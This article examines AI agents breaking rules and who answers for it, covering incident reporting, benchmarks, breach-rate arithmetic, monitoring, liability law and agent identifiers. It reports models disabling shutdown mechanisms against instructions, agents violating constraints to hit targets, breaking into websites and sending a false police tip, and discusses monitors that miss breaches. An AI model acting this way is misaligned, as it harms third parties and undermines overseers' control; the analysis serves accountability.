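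Anthropic's openness about a test model that had submitted visa applications led to a reprimand. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, to tell companies in October to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. The task force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" and plan a system for reporting incidents, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the companies that search hardest for misbehaviour are the ones that get into trouble, others will have a reason to search less. A reporting system will avoid this only if companies are worse off for hiding an incident, or failing to look for one, than for admitting it.

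An anonymous operator could investigate an agent's conduct too, but would gain little by publishing the results. MJ Rathbun's operator explained the attack on the Matplotlib volunteer, but only anonymously. If an anonymous operator's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip, the police would have had a message in a spam folder and nobody to call. Instead, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that they met Anthropic's representatives.

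Both Anthropic and OpenAI have had this problem. Fortune says that in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models. OpenAI's agents had also broken into websites while looking for information, including some run by the Australian government.

### Do agents keep to stated limits?

Several experiments have tested what agents do when a rule gets in the way of a task. *ST-WebAgentBench*, which Levy and colleagues published in 2024 and later expanded, gives web agents 222 tasks in business software, each with policies such as getting the user's consent before certain actions. The researchers tested three openly available agents and found that, on average, they broke a policy in more than a third of the tasks they completed.

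*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under more pressure. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent had to reach a performance target that was easier to meet by violating an ethical, legal or safety constraint. The 12 models had violation rates from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine between 30% and 50%. The spread is encouraging in one way, because it means that a developer can build a capable model that rarely violates constraints under this pressure.

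AI agents may disobey even a direct order. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when they were instructed not to interfere with it. Newer models have replaced all of these, so how often they did so is weak evidence about today's agents.

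Anthropic tested whether its model Claude had attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It adds that Claude never tried to hide what it had done. The October cases were much milder, but some came from staff's everyday use of the model, so working around restrictions isn't confined to hacking exercises.

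Monitoring of real use gives far lower rates of rule-breaking than these experiments. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Both sets of figures can be right, because experimenters choose situations in which a rule blocks the goal, and most everyday requests involve no such conflict. If a rule blocked the goal in one response out of 1,000, and the model got around it in one out of 10,000 of all responses, it would be breaking the rule in 10% of the cases where it mattered. Monitors also miss some breaches, so the true rate could be higher.

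Fewer tests cover websites' own rules. Chen and colleagues checked whether page fetchers read robots.txt and complied with servers' requests to wait, but fetchers only load pages, while agents can also log in, fill in forms and buy things. A site's terms of use may include a ban on automated purchases deep in a long legal document, and an agent that buys something without opening that document will break the rule unknowingly.

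### Small rates and large numbers

A company can sincerely want its agents to follow every rule, come very close, and still cause many breaches. If r is the share of actions that break a rule and N is the number of actions, then

expected breaches = r × N

An agent that breaks a rule once in every 100,000 actions will commit about 1,000 breaches in 100 million actions. A human assistant with the same rate who took 100 actions a day, 250 days a year, would commit one every four years, and most employers would call that assistant scrupulous. The agent is equally scrupulous per action, but the assistant would need 4,000 years to take as many actions.

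The limit reported for Mythos Preview, below 0.01%, is looser than the 1 in 100,000 in this example. It is consistent with up to 10,000 attempts to get around restrictions in 100 million completions, though many of these may be trivial. Even the lower rate is excellent only if each breach does little harm, such as adding some load to a server. It would still mean 1,000 breaches in 100 million completions, which is far too many if one breach can misdirect a murder inquiry.

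Breaches by copies of one model are correlated. Two copies that encounter the same web form in the same circumstances will tend to do the same thing, so one flaw can produce hundreds of similar breaches before anyone notices. This similarity also helps with repair, because retraining the model or adding a block can correct every copy the developer runs.

A company with complete records may still struggle to state its breach rate. Anthropic found its first three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, so the four break-ins amount to about one in 120 million. The first set of transcripts came from cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, while the second included a great deal of low-risk work. Adding harmless actions to the total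 can make a breach rate look thousands of times lower.

There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person working round the clock would have needed more than 17 years to review the flagged transcripts. Reviews like this also come after the harm. Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A filter that caught 99% of attempted breaches would let through only 10 of every 1,000. Anthropic's classifier would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, though, because Haiku was supposed to be on the internet.

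### Who answers for an agent's breach

Claude cannot be sued, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. That could be the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built it into a product and set its permissions, or the user who gave it the task. Anthropic filled all three roles in the Philadelphia case, but usually different parties fill them, and each can blame the others.

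Laws that depend on what somebody knew or intended fit these cases badly. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing one has none. A person who sent the tip Claude sent could have broken that law, but no human at Anthropic is known to have been aware of it at the time. The main federal anti-hacking law likewise requires intentional access.

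Negligence depends instead on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. That test suits agents better, and it gets harder for a company to pass with each incident the company has already seen. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including which of those three parties was careless.

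The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the time police waste on a false tip.

Economists usually want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and with AI agents that party varies from case to case. If a customer asks an agent to book a restaurant and it lies on the form, the developer is best placed to train it not to lie. If a deployer removes the step where a human confirms each purchase, the deployer should be liable for unwanted purchases. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote "Don't stand down" into the agent's instructions, which is a good reason to blame the operator. Courts have not settled on such a scheme.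 In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court treated Perplexity's customer as the one who had accessed Amazon's computers. That approach could expose users to claims over conduct they never asked for, but the court did not decide how to treat more autonomous agents.

Lawsuits also work poorly against many small harms. If 1,000 breaches each cost a different website $50, the total is $50,000, but no single victim will hire a lawyer. A regulator or a class action can combine the claims if somebody can link the breaches to the same agent.

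### Identifiers and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) examines ways of making that link. An agent identifier would accompany an agent's actions and show which system was acting and perhaps whom to contact. An activity log would record what the agent did. Signed bot identities can already prove which company a visitor comes from, but a company may run millions of agents at once, so tracing one action also requires knowing which agent took it and for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that tie an agent to the person who authorised it and state what that person allowed it to do.

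If the Philadelphia tip had carried an identifier, the police website could have rejected it automatically, or its staff could have contacted Anthropic that day. This assumes that the website checks for identifiers and that the agent attaches one when it fills in an ordinary form, where its entry would otherwise look like anyone else's.

The privacy objection is serious because the tasks people give agents reveal a lot about them. A full log might show that someone looked for a divorce lawyer, asked about a medical test and applied for a job elsewhere. Hackers could steal the log, and a court could order the company to hand it over. A permanent identifier would also let websites recognise the same person's agent from one site to the next. Anthropic's big scan covered transcripts largely from its own testing and training. Searching customers' sessions in the same way would require software,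 and sometimes staff, to read their private business.

Careful design can reduce these risks. An agent could show each website a different number that only the company running the agent could connect to a customer. Logs could record actions such as submitting a form without keeping the whole conversation, and companies could delete them after a fixed time. They would need to keep the logs long enough, though, because Anthropic took 81 days to report the Philadelphia tip, and logs deleted after 30 days would have been gone by then.

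Even a good system of this kind covers only operators who take part. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine can leave off the identifier, and holds the only copy of the log.
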